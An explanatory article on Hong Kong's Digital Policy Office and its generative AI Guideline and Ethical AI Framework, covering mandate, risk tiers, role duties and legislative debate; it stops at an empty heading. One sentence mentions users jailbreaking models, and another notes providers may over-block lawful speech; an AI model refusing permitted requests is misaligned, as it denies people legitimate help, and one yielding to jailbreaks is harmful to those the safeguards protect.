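# Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office and its generative AI guideline

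## The office: origin, mandate and place among Hong Kong's AI authorities

The Digital Policy Office (DPO) is the Hong Kong government department for digital government, data governance and information technology policy. Hong Kong, a special administrative region of China with its own legal system, has no general statute on artificial intelligence. The DPO has issued non-binding guidance, which carries no penalty of its own for ignoring it. The Hong Kong Generative Artificial Intelligence Technical and Application Guideline (the Guideline) is for everyone who builds, offers or uses generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The Ethical Artificial Intelligence Framework (the Framework) began as a manual for the government's own projects. The office published the Guideline in April 2025 and revised both documents in December 2025.

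### Formation and leadership

The government formed the DPO in July 2024 by merging the Office of the Government Chief Information Officer (OGCIO) with the Efficiency Office. The OGCIO ran government IT policy and first published the Framework, while the Efficiency Office helped departments streamline their procedures. According to Wikipedia's *Digital Policy Office*, both already belonged to the Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau, which now oversees the DPO.

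The office's stated mission helps explain why the OGCIO and the Efficiency Office were merged. Tony Wong (黃志光), then the Commissioner for Digital Policy, presented it in a public talk in January 2026. *轉型中的數字香港* ("Digital Hong Kong in transition"; 黃, 2026) lists building a digital government, supporting the sustainable development of the digital economy and society, bringing convenience to citizens and businesses, making policy around data, people and results, and raising the government's efficiency and quality of service. Efficiency had been the Efficiency Office's responsibility, and most of the rest had been the OGCIO's. The list does not include supervising private companies.

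The Commissioner ranks at directorate grade 6 in the civil service, and the post was held on an acting basis from at least April to October 2026. Wong was still Commissioner on 27 January, according to the Digital Policy Office's *What's New* page. By 14 April, Daniel Cheung (張宜偉) was addressing an international conference as Acting Commissioner. *數字辦辦第二場AI賦能政務論壇* (陳, 2026), a 6 October report on a DPO forum about AI in public administration, gives him the same title. The Chief Executive gave the office its new AI duties in September, while it had no permanent head.

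### What the office can and cannot do

The DPO's authority is firmest over the government's own computers. It writes the Government IT Security Policy and Guidelines, which cover the use of AI tools by bureaux and departments (the policy-making and executive units of the Hong Kong government). The government backs these rules with regular vulnerability scans, surprise checks and compliance audits, according to Cheung (2026) in *Speech by the Acting Commissioner for Digital Policy, Mr Daniel Cheung, JP*.

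In early 2026, the DPO used this authority to advise departments not to install AI agents on computers connected to the government's internal network. These agents are programs that carry out tasks by themselves once a user has given an instruction. They had become a craze on the Mainland, where regulators had warned about badly configured ones. Before installing any software, departments must also assess the risks and whether they need it. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ19*, a written reply to a legislator in April 2026, describes these steps.

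The office also runs shared platforms. The largest is iAM Smart, a digital identity that residents use to log in to services and sign documents. According to Wong, it had more than 4 million registered users and over 1,300 online services by January 2026. For departments with their own AI projects, the DPO has engaged outside specialists in AI and data science and provides core technical services.

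Since September 2025 the Commissioner, who heads the DPO, has also served as secretary-general of the AI Efficacy Enhancement Team, which steers departments towards using AI in their procedures. China Daily (2025) reported that two more senior officials direct the team, with the Deputy Chief Secretary for Administration as leader and the Secretary for Innovation, Technology and Industry as deputy leader. The Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau's *Work on Promoting Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem Development and the “AI for All”* (2026) gives the targets as AI tools in 100 administrative procedures during 2026 and in at least 200 by the end of 2027. At the October forum Cheung said that the first 30 projects were in place.

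The office can only advise, train and persuade private firms. For example, it runs the Safe AI@Workplace Empowerment Programme with the Hong Kong Internet Registration Corporation, which administers the .hk domain. By October 2026 the programme had drawn about 14,000 attendances at free training and generated about 1,200 template AI policies for employers, according to *立會九題：政府推計劃助企業安全用AI* (陳, 2026). It also offers 150 free one-to-one consultations. These figures count activity and don't show whether companies use the policies.

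The DPO has no power to license an AI company, inspect its models or fine it. Wikipedia's entry puts the office in charge of the "regulation" of information technology, which overstates its power over private firms. The office's own slides have also been confusing. The Digital Policy Office's *AI Governance in Immediate Action* (2025) has a column headed "Regulatory Strategy" that lists "full prohibition" for the most dangerous AI systems and "annual compliance audits" for some less dangerous ones. A year later, Cheung's *Pragmatic Approach in AI Governance* (2026) showed the same column with the heading "Governance Strategy". The newer heading is more accurate, since no law obliges a private firm to submit to a DPO audit.

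The government may modestly extend the office's reach. In April 2026 it promised to "consider extending" the government's IT security rules, which are already online for any organisation to copy, to organisations and individuals outside government. It gave no date and did not explain whether the extended rules would be binding.

### The other authorities

The absence of an AI statute does not put AI outside the law. Hong Kong's ordinances on indecent images and personal privacy apply whether or not someone used AI to make the picture, as ministers told legislators in the Hong Kong government's *LCQ6* of March 2026. Blackmail with a deepfake (a realistic fake image, voice or video) is still blackmail, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Around these general laws, several public bodies issue AI guidance for their own fields:

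- The Privacy Commissioner enforces the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance. The Commissioner's AI publications include ethical guidance from 2021, a model data protection framework from 2024 and a 2025 checklist for employers whose staff use generative AI. In August 2026 the Commissioner added guidance on agents, with the DPO as a supporting organisation, according to HKU's *PCPD* (2026).
- The Hong Kong Monetary Authority supervises banks. It has issued high-level principles on AI, guidance on protecting consumers when banks use generative AI, and guidance on using AI to spot suspicious transactions. It also runs a sandbox, a supervised trial environment, which it has opened to securities, insurance and pension firms as well as banks, as TVB's *施政報告2026｜加大推動各行各業應用AI 研立法規管深偽技術相關詐騙罪案* (2026) reported.
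- The Securities and Futures Commission guides the brokers and fund managers that it licenses. The DPO left it off its 2025 list of sector guidance, though the list does include a policy statement on AI in financial markets from the Financial Services and the Treasury Bureau.
- The Judiciary has guidelines on generative AI for judges, judicial officers and support staff.

Two publicly funded research bodies also have a role. The Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center (HKGAI), led from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, worked with the DPO on the Guideline. It also builds HKGAI V1, a large language model that Chan (2025) presented in *Governing the Future* as the start of a home-grown AI ecosystem. The government wholly owns the newer Hong Kong Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Institute, which has HK$1 billion in public money. Its tasks include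 setting AI standards, assessing the safety of AI systems, advising firms on compliance and making recommendations on governance. If it does all this, companies that want their models tested will go to the institute rather than the DPO.

In practice, the bodies' roles overlap. A bank that offers its customers a chatbot has to consider the Monetary Authority's expectations, the privacy ordinance and the Guideline. The Monetary Authority can act against the bank as its supervisor, and the Privacy Commissioner can enforce the ordinance. The DPO has neither power, so its advice matters most where there is no sector regulator, as with a small software firm or a member of the public who posts a synthetic video.

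### The working group and the 2026 strategy

The government has been reviewing whether existing laws are enough. The Chief Executive, John Lee, proposed a cross-departmental group in September 2025. On 6 March 2026, the Secretary for Justice convened a steering committee to set up the group, called the Inter-Departmental Working Group to Review Legislation to Support Wider Application of AI. Each bureau and department examines the laws in its own field for loopholes, and the group then considers remedies, which may be new legislation or administrative measures. The bureaux had begun their studies by June 2026. In July, the government was still describing the work as a preliminary study, with more specific work to follow.

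Lee's Policy Address of 16 September 2026, the annual statement of the government's programme, widened the effort. The official summary, 香港政府新聞網's *普及人工智能 建設國際創科中心* (2026), gives seven areas of AI risk governance. In them the government will:

1. fight crime that uses AI, study new laws on deepfake offences, and create a power to take down online content that may be financial fraud;
2. strengthen the protection of users who are minors;
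3. encourage the market to assess the ethical risks of AI;
4. promote safe and orderly use of AI across industries;
5. study who is legally liable when an AI product causes an accident;
6. study the effect of AI on employment;
7. issue guidance on managing AI agents.

The Chief Secretary for Administration, the most senior official under the Chief Executive, coordinates all seven. The DPO gains a new post, the AI專員, to help the policy bureaux carry them out. "AI commissioner" is a literal translation, not an official English title. The post's rank is unclear from the title, because 專員 appears in the Chinese title of the Commissioner for Digital Policy but can also mean a lower-ranking officer. The official summary lists no power to overrule the bureaux or to act against companies.

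Much of the legal work lies outside the DPO. The Secretary for Justice, Paul Lam (林定國), told reporters that the Department of Justice had a major role in three of the areas (crime, minors and liability). According to 香港政府新聞網's *人工智能發展與治理並重* (2026), a new task group under the working group will study children's use of social media, including their interactions with AI. The working group will also check whether current law can settle liability for accidents. At the same press conference, Lee gave the DPO the task, already within its remit, of demanding strict declarations from suppliers when the government buys AI products.

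The plans had moved forward a little by early October. On 26 September Lam said that the Law Reform Commission, which advises on changes to the law, was considering whether to deal with AI-related offences first, separately from its wider review of cybercrime. He hoped for a public consultation by the end of the year at the earliest, as 香港中通社's *香港將設專責小組研究規管未成年人使用社媒及AI* (2026) reported. On 8 October he told legislators that his department would lead a separate task group on liability. In the same debate Sun Dong, the Secretary for Innovation, Technology and Industry, said that the DPO would create the AI post and, with the new research institute, publish the guidance on agents. Neither had been done by then, three weeks after the Policy Address, according to 香港商報's *林定國：將成立專責小組 研究運用AI產品造成損害的法律責任* (2026).

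### Guidance or legislation

Officials defend the present arrangement mainly by arguing that AI risks differ too much for one law. In April Cheung contrasted Hong Kong's "risk-based, flexible" approach with "stringent, one-size-fits-all regulation". In a June interview reported in 香港中通社's *香港律政司研立法規管人工智能* (2026), Lam accepted that the government may need legislation against harmful uses such as deepfake fraud, while guidance or public education could deal with others. In September he added that some places have adopted a whole body of AI law, but that Hong Kong prefers to control particular risks so as not to hold back the technology. He also said that existing statutes cover some crimes committed with new technology, but that their drafters had no concept of AI, and the government must work out whether AI-generated material needs its own legal definition.

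The claim of flexibility has some merit. The DPO revised the Guideline eight months after publishing it, and few legislatures amend a statute that quickly. The drawback is that the revised text, like the original, is not binding.

In March 2026 the legislator Elizabeth Quat cited views that Hong Kong's regulation of AI was inadequate. She asked whether the government would follow the Mainland and Korea with a dedicated law on AI-generated content, including compulsory labels. Lillian Cheong, the Acting Secretary for Innovation, Technology and Industry, answered that the working group was preparing its review and that the government had not decided whether to legislate on individual issues.

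Michelle Tang returned to the subject in July. She noted that the Mainland's labelling rules had been in force since September 2025 and that the European Union was drafting a code of practice, and asked whether Hong Kong would set out legal duties for those who make and spread synthetic content. She also asked for a law against faking a person's voice or likeness without consent. In the Hong Kong government's *LCQ11*, Sun replied that the Guideline already recommends labels and watermarks, and he described the working group and the Law Reform Commission's study of cybercrime. He did not directly address a right to one's own voice and likeness.

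The official case does not really answer these requests, because neither legislator asked for a single law to govern all AI. A labelling duty or a right over one's likeness would be a law targeting a particular risk, which is the approach Lam favours. The September strategy partly addresses the requests with its study of deepfake offences and proposed takedown power, but the official summary of its seven areas does not mention labelling.

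Missing data also weakens the argument for matching controls to risks. Tang had asked how many blackmail cases since 2025 involved deepfakes. The police received 2,143 blackmail reports between January 2025 and May 2026 but do not count those involving AI separately, because they treat AI as a tool rather than a category of crime. This is a reasonable way to record offences, but it leaves the government without a figure for one of the harms it proposes to control in proportion to their size.

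Other critics accept that legislation will be slow and focus on what should happen in the meantime. A commentary in China Daily (2025) welcomed the plan for a working group but called interim measures "essential", and proposed that private companies adopt ethical principles drawn from the DPO's Framework until formal laws arrive. In the October 2026 debate, some legislators similarly asked for guidance for children, by age group, before the review ends. Lam was receptive, and said that legislation was one option and that handbooks for minors, teachers and parents would be more flexible. He had said in September that the government had no settled position on whether Hong Kong should copy Australia's age limit for social media.

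## The Generative AI Guideline: risk tiers, duties and reception

### Drafting and versions

The DPO commissioned the Guideline from HKGAI, a centre that itself builds generative models, and asked it to suggest codes of practice on accuracy, responsibility and information security. According to the Hong Kong Government's *Digital Policy Office releases Hong Kong Generative Artificial Intelligence Technical and Application*, HKGAI drew on practical applications and industry comments, and the DPO considered the centre's recommendations before publishing the Guideline on 15 April 2025. Tony Wong, then the Commissioner, hoped it would reduce risks and encourage more people to use generative AI.

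The current version of the Digital Policy Office's *Hong Kong Generative Artificial Intelligence Technical and Application Guideline* (2025) is 1.1. Its three lead authors, Sirui Han, Yike Guo and Hongying Huang, hold posts at both HKGAI and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

Version 1.1 has no list of changes, so it is hard to tell what the December revision added. The three roles and five dimensions of governance date from April. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2025), a law firm, described the roles in the first version, and Conventus Law's *Navigating Hong Kong’s New Generative AI Guidelines* described the dimensions. The heading "Governance Strategy" above the measures for each risk tier is probably new, since the DPO's 2025 slides still had "Regulatory Strategy". Other parts look unchanged, since the guideline still lists GPT-4o, o1 and o1-mini, all from 2024, as the models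 running ChatGPT.

### Limitations, risks and principles

The Guideline starts with how generative models fail. A model learns statistical patterns from its training data and uses them to produce new content, so it can state something false in fluent prose, an error called hallucination. Developers can reduce hallucination, for example by having the model retrieve outside documents before it answers, but the Digital Policy Office accepts that they cannot yet eliminate it.

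The other limitations are bias, opacity (even developers struggle to explain an output), weak mathematical reasoning, large changes in output after small changes in the prompt, and corrupted or outdated data. Further risks arise once a company turns a model into a service. Users may produce violent or pornographic material, spread convincing rumours, or "jailbreak" the model (trick it into answering requests it should refuse). The service may also leak what users type into it.

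The DPO considers these risks at four stages: planning and data collection, model development, deployment, and use. Human oversight should increase with the impact of each stage. People can work alongside the AI on less important decisions, but on more important ones they should do most of the deciding and use the AI as an aid.

Five "dimensions" set out the areas that need governing: personal data privacy, intellectual property, crime prevention, reliability and trustworthiness, and system security. Five principles then describe good conduct:

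- compliance with laws and regulations;
- security and transparency;
- accuracy and reliability;
- fairness and objectivity;
- practicality and efficiency.

The two lists overlap a good deal, but fairness appears only among the principles. There, the DPO asks for controls against content that discriminates on grounds including political opinion, gender, age, ethnicity, health and income. Under the compliance principle, a company that serves a market with stricter rules than Hong Kong's should meet those rules too.

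An appendix applies the guideline to nine sectors, and most of its advice is concrete. Licensed professionals should review AI-assisted diagnoses, human teachers should settle final grades, and lawyers should keep confidential cases out of public AI services that lack security guarantees. The advice on finance is less consistent. It first recommends an opt-in to generative AI for customers where possible, then cites the Monetary Authority's circular, which asks banks for an opt-out in the early stage of deployment. Banks will presumably follow the circular, since the Authority supervises them.

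### The four risk tiers

The DPO sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and attaches measures to each tier.

| Risk tier | Examples | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Uses that harm people or threaten their safety; subliminal manipulation | Full prohibition; legal liability for developing or deploying the system |
| High | Healthcare diagnostics; autonomous vehicles | Conformity assessment (a check against set requirements); a human in the loop; real-time monitoring |
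| Limited | Recruitment tools; educational AI | Transparency; a way for users to opt out; annual compliance audits |
| Low | Spam filters; creative tools | Self-certification |

The guideline's definitions of its risk tiers are very short. An unacceptable system poses "existential threats", a high-risk one is a "critical infrastructure" system, and a limited-risk one has "moderate societal impact". The guideline gives no test for classifying a product that is not among its examples, such as a chatbot that gives emotional support. Several of the examples, including spam filters and autonomous vehicles, are not typical generative AI, which suggests that the drafters adapted a scheme for AI in general.

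The tiers classify systems, but some of the worst harms come from particular outputs. An image generator counts as a creative tool, so it is low-risk and its maker need only self-certify. Under a later passage, however, a deepfake or a picture of an identity document made with that generator is "high-risk AI-generated content" and should carry a watermark that nobody can remove. The DPO doesn't explain how the two ratings relate, and current techniques can't guarantee that a watermark is irremovable.

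### Duties of developers, providers and users

The most detailed part of the Guideline divides the work among three roles.

**Technology Developers** create, train and maintain the underlying models. They should set up teams for data, algorithms, quality control and compliance. Before releasing a model, they should test it for resistance to attacks and for data leaks, measure its performance with concrete metrics, and involve users in the testing. They should ensure that people can intervene while the model runs. The DPO also wants them to disclose their training data sources where feasible, and to undergo audits for accuracy, bias, harmful output and privacy.

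**Service Providers** turn models into products. They should choose a base model that complies with Hong Kong law, label generated images and videos, and let users opt out of having their data train future models. They should also handle complaints about personal data, arrange regular independent audits, and run a small pilot before a wide launch. Their risk assessments should cover the data, the model, the setting where people will use it, and how the service is managed, including outside suppliers.

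**Service Users** include anyone who spreads AI-generated content. They should check what they receive, remove identifying details before entering personal data, and disclose when AI helped to produce content or make a decision. An organisation that adopts generative AI should also write a staff policy. The DPO lists 15 topics for the policy to cover, from permitted tools and devices to the consequences of a breach, and refers to the Privacy Commissioner's 2025 checklist for employers.

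### A worked example: a recruitment tool

Suppose a small Hong Kong firm sells employers a tool that reads CVs, ranks the applicants and summarises each one. The firm rents the underlying model from a larger company. Under the Guideline, the larger company is the Technology Developer, the small firm is the Service Provider, and the employers are Service Users.

Recruitment tools are one of the DPO's own examples of limited risk. The small firm should therefore:

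- explain to employers how the tool works and where it is unreliable;
- offer users a way to opt out;
- undergo a compliance audit every year;
- check the larger company's model for legal compliance and its reliability as a supplier;
- test the rankings for bias, and run a pilot before a full launch;
- agree financial and security terms with each employer;
- reassess security after any major change to the tool.

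The employer should also have a member of staff review the rankings and disclose that it used AI in the decision. The advice to anonymise personal data is hard to apply here, because a CV consists almost entirely of personal data. The employer could remove names, photographs and ages, but a career history may still identify the applicant.

The roles become less clear if the small firm adapts the model. The Guideline's introduction counts those who "determine the use of technology" as Technology Developers, a much broader definition than the later one, which is based on creating and training models. A firm that retrains its rented model on old hiring decisions might reasonably take on both sets of duties.

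The guideline gives no role to the job applicant, who has the most to lose. The applicant doesn't use the tool, so the "user opt-out" in the limited-risk tier seems to belong to the employer who chose to buy it. Applicants can benefit from disclosure and bias checks, but the guideline gives them no clear right to ask for a human decision. Hong Kong's privacy and anti-discrimination laws still apply and protect applicants more firmly than the tier does.

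### The same tool under the EU AI Act

The tiers closely resemble those of the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and which the DPO summarises in an appendix. Both have four levels with nearly the same names, but they classify the recruitment tool differently. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, as well as some educational systems, such as those that decide admissions or assess students. The DPO's own Framework also rates recruitment tools differently from the Guideline.

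In the EU, the small firm would have to manage risks throughout the tool's life, document its design, keep logs and make human oversight possible. It would also have to complete a conformity assessment before selling the tool. For recruitment tools, the firm can usually do this assessment itself, so the EU does not require an outside inspector either. Unlike the Hong Kong guideline, the Act specifies the requirements, and authorities can fine companies that breach them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower ceilings for small firms.

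The Hong Kong text is stricter on paper than the Act for the lower risk tiers. The Act's duties for limited-risk systems mainly concern transparency and don't include an annual audit, and most low-risk systems are left unregulated.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the start date for the duties on recruitment tools. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The Act covers foreign providers that serve users in the EU, so a Hong Kong firm with European customers needs to check which date now applies.

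### Who checks, and who is responsible

Hong Kong has no general AI statute behind the measures in the tiers, although they are worded like law. The Guideline does not name a body to prohibit unacceptable systems, a standard for conformity assessments or a recipient for annual audit reports. It introduces the tiers as part of a "proposed" framework. A company that skips its audit breaks no rule, but it may still face action by the privacy regulator or in court if someone is harmed.

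The drafters seem aware of the problem. The guideline's passage on deployment says that a clear account of which authorities have jurisdiction over which AI matters can strengthen governance, but it doesn't provide one. In *LCQ13*, a written reply to a legislator in March 2026, the Hong Kong Government said it expects the new AI research institute to help develop the missing standards.

The appendix lists "mandating clear labelling and traceability" among the measures in Hong Kong's strategy against deepfakes. But no law requires such labels, so for now they are only a recommendation.

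The passages on responsibility are harder to reconcile. The Guideline's section on developers states that responsibility for accuracy "must rest with developers and providers, not users", but its section on users holds the person who spreads AI-generated content ultimately responsible for its effects. These could be read as separate duties, with the provider answering for the quality of the tool and the user for the decision to publish. That reading works for a user who knowingly posts a fake, but less well for a shop owner who asks a chatbot about a product, receives a plausible falsehood and puts it in an advertisement. The provider is responsible for the error and the owner for spreading it, but the Guideline gives no way to divide the loss between them.

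Providers also cannot fully meet their duty. They are responsible for ensuring that their systems do not produce "illegal, non-compliant, or inappropriate content", but the DPO accepts in the chapter on limitations that nobody can eliminate hallucination. The guideline does not define "inappropriate", so a cautious provider may block lawful speech. The DPO acknowledges a tension between preventing harm and protecting free expression, but discusses it mainly in connection with law enforcement.

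Some of the inconsistency may come from how the text was put together. The sentence about users comes from two paragraphs that argue for "higher standards" and wider audits and end by predicting a more effective Guideline. A paragraph on open-source models ends by recommending "such a comparison", as if asking for an addition to a draft. These passages read like reviewers' comments that the drafters copied in without adjusting the surrounding text. Because of the inconsistency, a company can find support for quite different positions, and a court would have to turn to contract, negligence or defamation law to choose between them.

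The technical chapter was also out of date when it appeared. The DPO wrote in December 2025 that generative AI tends to do less well on problems that require mathematical logic and can even miscount. Five months earlier, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each reached a gold-medal score on the problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, solving five of the six with proofs in ordinary language. Models still make simple mistakes, so the advice to check their answers remains sound, but a reader who relied on this chapter would badly underestimate what they can do.

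### AI agents

The Guideline has one short entry on AI agents, in a list of things that generative AI can do. It describes them as systems that perceive their surroundings, make decisions and take actions, and gives autonomous vehicles, robots and investment as examples. It has no matching entry among the risks. The closest is a warning that software components may inherit permissions they should not have. This is a real danger with agents, but the Guideline presents it as a general problem of combining systems.

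This omission matters because most of the Guideline assumes that a user will read an answer and verify it before deciding what to do. An agent with access to an email account may send a message before anyone has read it.

In April 2026 the legislator Michelle Tang asked for security guidelines specifically for agents. The government pointed to the Guideline, the Framework and its IT security rules. It also described separate advice that users should strictly isolate the environment an agent runs in, manage its credentials carefully and watch for official security updates. The advice is sensible, but it deals more with intrusion and leaks than with an agent that does the wrong thing while working normally.

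The government promised guidance on agents in the September 2026 Policy Address but had not published it by early November, when the Secretary for Innovation, Technology and Industry told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that publication was planned for 2027. Departments will meanwhile try out agents internally, 陳 reported. The group that coordinates this and the other six risk measures held its first meeting in November, according to 陳. Until the DPO's guidance arrives, the main official document on agents is the Privacy Commissioner's August 2026 guidance, which focuses on personal data.

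### Reception and uptake

Law firms soon wrote about the Guideline. DLA Piper's *Hong Kong released GenAI Technical and Application Guideline* (2025) came out two weeks after the Guideline was published and presented it as encouragement to use generative AI safely and responsibly. Hauzen, in an article on Conventus Law, called it a roadmap for businesses, and Wai of ONC Lawyers also wrote about it. Such articles help clients navigate a long document, but they are not evidence that the Guideline works. The Standard's *Government unveils guideline on generative AI* largely repeated the DPO's description. No academic or industry study of the Guideline's effects seems to have been published.

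The government doesn't appear to have made an assessment either. In March 2026 the legislator Sunny Tan asked whether it had assessed how well the Guideline and the Framework prevent chatbots from leading users to suicide or crime. The government described what the documents recommend and when it last updated them, but reported no assessment. Tan also asked how it would encourage overseas providers, which run many popular chatbots, to follow the recommendations. The government replied that these companies "may refer to" the documents and must obey Hong Kong law if they operate there.

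The Social Welfare Department lists the Guideline as a resource for non-governmental organisations. The Privacy Commissioner and the DPO have also set up a sandbox in which 15 applicants will receive free advice on the Guideline and on privacy, along with technical help from two public technology bodies. Applications closed on 30 October 2026, according to PCPD (2026). The sandbox is small, but its results could be more informative than anything published so far because the firms will apply the Guideline to real products while officials observe.

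The workplace AI scheme has reached far more people. But the roughly 14,000 training attendances, which 陳 reported from a government reply to legislators on 11 November 2026, count someone who takes three courses three times. The courses also teach the safe use of AI in general rather than the Guideline in particular. The policy templates come closer to a change in practice, because the Guideline recommends a written staff policy, but a firm can generate a template and never adopt it. Even if 1,200 separate firms had adopted one, they would be fewer than one in 200 of Hong Kong's more than 300,000 small and medium-sized businesses.

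The DPO could collect better evidence without much difficulty. It could ask participants six months later whether their employer had adopted a policy, which tools it had restricted and whether anyone had audited them. It could also count how many providers label their output or offer an opt-out from training, since outsiders can check both.

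## The Ethical AI Framework: how a project is assessed

The Framework is older than the Guideline. A department applies it to one IT project at a time. The project team fills in a long questionnaire before work starts and updates it for as long as the system runs.

### From internal manual to version 2.0

The OGCIO, later merged into the DPO, wrote the Framework in 2021 for the government's internal reference and updated it in 2023, according to slides by the Digital Policy Office (2025). *Hong Kong*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, dates the first public version to August 2023. Wu's *Hong Kong’s emerging AI governance framework* describes a wider promotion to all organisations in December 2025, though any company had already been able to use the Framework for more than two years.

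The 2023 revisions were minor. In June, version 1.1 added references to the Privacy Commissioner's ethical guidance and the Mainland's Personal Information Protection Law, and expanded an appendix on generative AI. Versions 1.2 and 1.3 only updated that appendix's references. Version 1.4, the Digital Policy Office's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2024), replaced the OGCIO's name with the DPO's on 25 July 2024.

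In the current version 2.0 of the *Ethical Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the Digital Policy Office updated all five main sections and removed the generative AI appendix, leaving that subject largely to the Guideline.

Some of the rewording removed specific commitments. Version 1.4 defined fairness as including "refraining from using datasets that contain discriminatory biases". The new definition omits this, although a later example still calls for unbiased training data. In question 2 of the questionnaire, version 1.4 gave the protection of "freedom of religion, thought and speech" as an example of a worthwhile objective. Version 2.0 replaced this with "protection of rights", but it still mentions political opinion and religion in the fairness principle and among the types of sensitive data.

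Version 2.0 also adds a list of laws that AI projects must obey. It covers privacy, intellectual property and discrimination, as well as the Basic Law (Hong Kong's constitutional document), the Safeguarding National Security Ordinance and the national security law that Beijing enacted for Hong Kong in 2020. These laws already applied, so the list creates no new duty. It also gives teams little practical help. None of the questionnaire's 58 questions mentions national security, which is covered only by general questions about relevant legislation.

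The list of mainland Chinese standards grew from 7 to 26. The additions cover subjects such as labelling AI-generated content, securing training data and testing large models. The DPO presents them as examples of relevant standards, not as requirements for Hong Kong projects. All except the labelling standard have the prefix GB/T, which means they are only recommended, even on the Mainland. Over the same period, the list of standards from the International Organisation for Standardisation grew from 16 to 27, so the mainland standards did not replace international ones.

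### Who should follow it

The Digital Policy Office's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence Framework* and its accompanying web page both state that the Framework's principles, practices and assessment "should be adopted" for the government's AI projects. For other organisations they are for "general reference", so a company can use the whole questionnaire, borrow a few principles or ignore the Framework.

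On an earlier web page, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence Framework*, the OGCIO described the original framework as "for internal adoption within the Government". The published version adapts that text by removing or adjusting government-specific terms, so it may leave out instructions that only departments receive. Departments also have a separate AI Adoption Guide, which the Hong Kong Government listed alongside the Framework and the Guideline in November 2025.

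### Principles, lines of defence and lifecycle

The Framework has twelve principles. The DPO calls two of them "performance principles" and wants projects to meet them before relying on the rest:

- transparency and explainability, meaning that the organisation can explain the system's decisions to people in clear terms;
- reliability, robustness and security, meaning that the system works consistently over time, handles errors and resists attacks.

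The reasoning is clearest for reliability. If a system behaves unpredictably, passing a fairness test today is poor evidence that it will be fair next month.

Explainability is harder to treat as a precondition. The DPO accepts that the most accurate models are often the most opaque. A team can see how some simple models, such as decision trees, reached a result, but for a large neural network it may have only an approximate explanation made afterwards. Under Question 25, if nobody can explain the model, the team should assess the risk. So in practice a project can go ahead without fully meeting a principle that the DPO says "must be achieved".

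The other ten principles are fairness, diversity and inclusion, human oversight, lawfulness and compliance, data privacy, safety, accountability, beneficial AI, cooperation and openness, and sustainability and just transition. The DPO derives them from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Hong Kong ordinances. It acknowledges that fairness has many mathematical definitions, and that a team that chooses one will neglect some of what the others measure.

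Three "lines of defence" divide responsibility for a project:

1. The project team builds the system, identifies its risks and fills in the assessment.
2. The project steering committee and project assurance team set the acceptance criteria, review the assessment and approve the system.
3. The IT board, or the chief information officer (CIO) if there is no board, reviews and monitors high-risk projects. An Ethical AI Committee, which may include outside experts, can advise it.

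Many companies use a model with the same name, but their third line is usually internal audit, which is independent of management. In this framework, the third line is senior management. The IT board may be detached from a particular project, but it also steers the organisation's use of IT.

The lifecycle has six stages: strategy, planning, ecosystem, development, deployment, and operation and monitoring. "Ecosystem" mainly means choosing the technology and suppliers. The stages follow those of an ordinary IT project, except that teams often return to development after launch because a model can become less accurate as its data and surroundings change.

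### The risk gating questions

The AI Application Impact Assessment starts with eight risk gating questions:

- **a.** Is the system in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation?
- **b.** Is it in a social domain where nobody has used AI in Hong Kong before?
- **c.** Is it (i) highly autonomous, (ii) used in a complex environment or critical information infrastructure, and (iii) making automated decisions with significant or legal effects?
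- **d.** Does it use sensitive personal data, such as health records, biometrics or political opinions?
- **e.** Does it make complex decisions?
- **f.** Does it systematically observe or monitor people?
- **g.** Does it evaluate or score individuals?
- **h.** Does it process personal data on a large scale or combine data sets?

One "yes" makes the project high-risk. Question c counts as a "yes" only if all three parts apply, as with a self-driving vehicle. The questions are almost identical to those of 2024, except that version 2.0 adds "critical information infrastructure".

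The criteria in the Framework's practice guide don't match those in question c. The guide treats high autonomy, a complex environment and significant automated decisions as separate criteria, any one of which requires senior approval. It also leaves out public scrutiny and new social domains. A cleaning robot in a public park could therefore need senior approval under the practice guide but not under question c.

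The questions cover a wide range of projects. The DPO's examples of systems under public scrutiny include smart street lighting and parking, and almost any large neural network could count as making complex decisions. This breadth reduces the chance of missing a dangerous project, but it could also leave an IT board with too many projects to examine closely. The DPO lets organisations adapt the criteria and the IT board refine the definition of high risk as it gains experience, so two departments could classify the same system differently.

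The project manager checks the answers. If the project is high-risk, the IT board or CIO must endorse the assessment before work begins. Otherwise the steering committee and assurance team endorse it. The team has to complete the rest of the assessment in either case.

### The 58 questions and four reviews

The main questionnaire has 58 questions. Questions 1–5 cover the project's purpose and who is accountable for it, and questions 6–40 cover its management, data, testing and compliance. Questions 41–54 are about benefits, harms and safeguards, and the last four lead to the decision.

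Some are demanding. Question 26 asks whether a more manual method would be less risky, question 36 whether there is a way to stop the system safely, and question 47 whether it could harm democracy or users' mental health. The team answers in stages:

| Review | Questions answered for the first time | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Project request | 1–8, part of 9, 41–49, 57–58 | Steering committee and assurance team; IT board or CIO if high-risk |
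| 2. Analysis and design | Rest of 9, 10–14, 18–19, 22–29, part of 30, 31–34, part of 37, 52–56; also 15–17 if a third party supplies technology or data | Steering committee and assurance team |
| 3. Before rollout | 20–21, rest of 30, 35–36, rest of 37, 38–40, 50–51 | Steering committee and assurance team |
| 4. In operation, yearly or after a major change | None; the maintenance team updates earlier answers | Maintenance board and IT board or CIO, which handle serious problems and monitor high-risk projects |

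The team keeps a copy of the assessment from each review and updates earlier answers as the project develops. The updates matter because some questions come very early. For example, the team first answers Question 57, on how effective the overall safeguards are, at the project request. It has not yet designed most of those safeguards, so its first answer can only be a forecast.

At each phase the steering committee and assurance team make a "go or no-go" decision. If the team has not followed a recommended practice and finds a negative impact, it can propose a remedy or explain in writing why the project should continue. The assessment has no pass mark. Question 58 is whether the project has "an appropriate balance of benefits and mitigated risks".

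It is unclear how often the IT board must approve a high-risk project. The practice guide calls for the board to review the project both before it starts and before deployment. But the review timetable assigns the pre-deployment review only to the steering committee and assurance team, and another passage adds the board's endorsement "as appropriate".

### A worked example: a job-matching service

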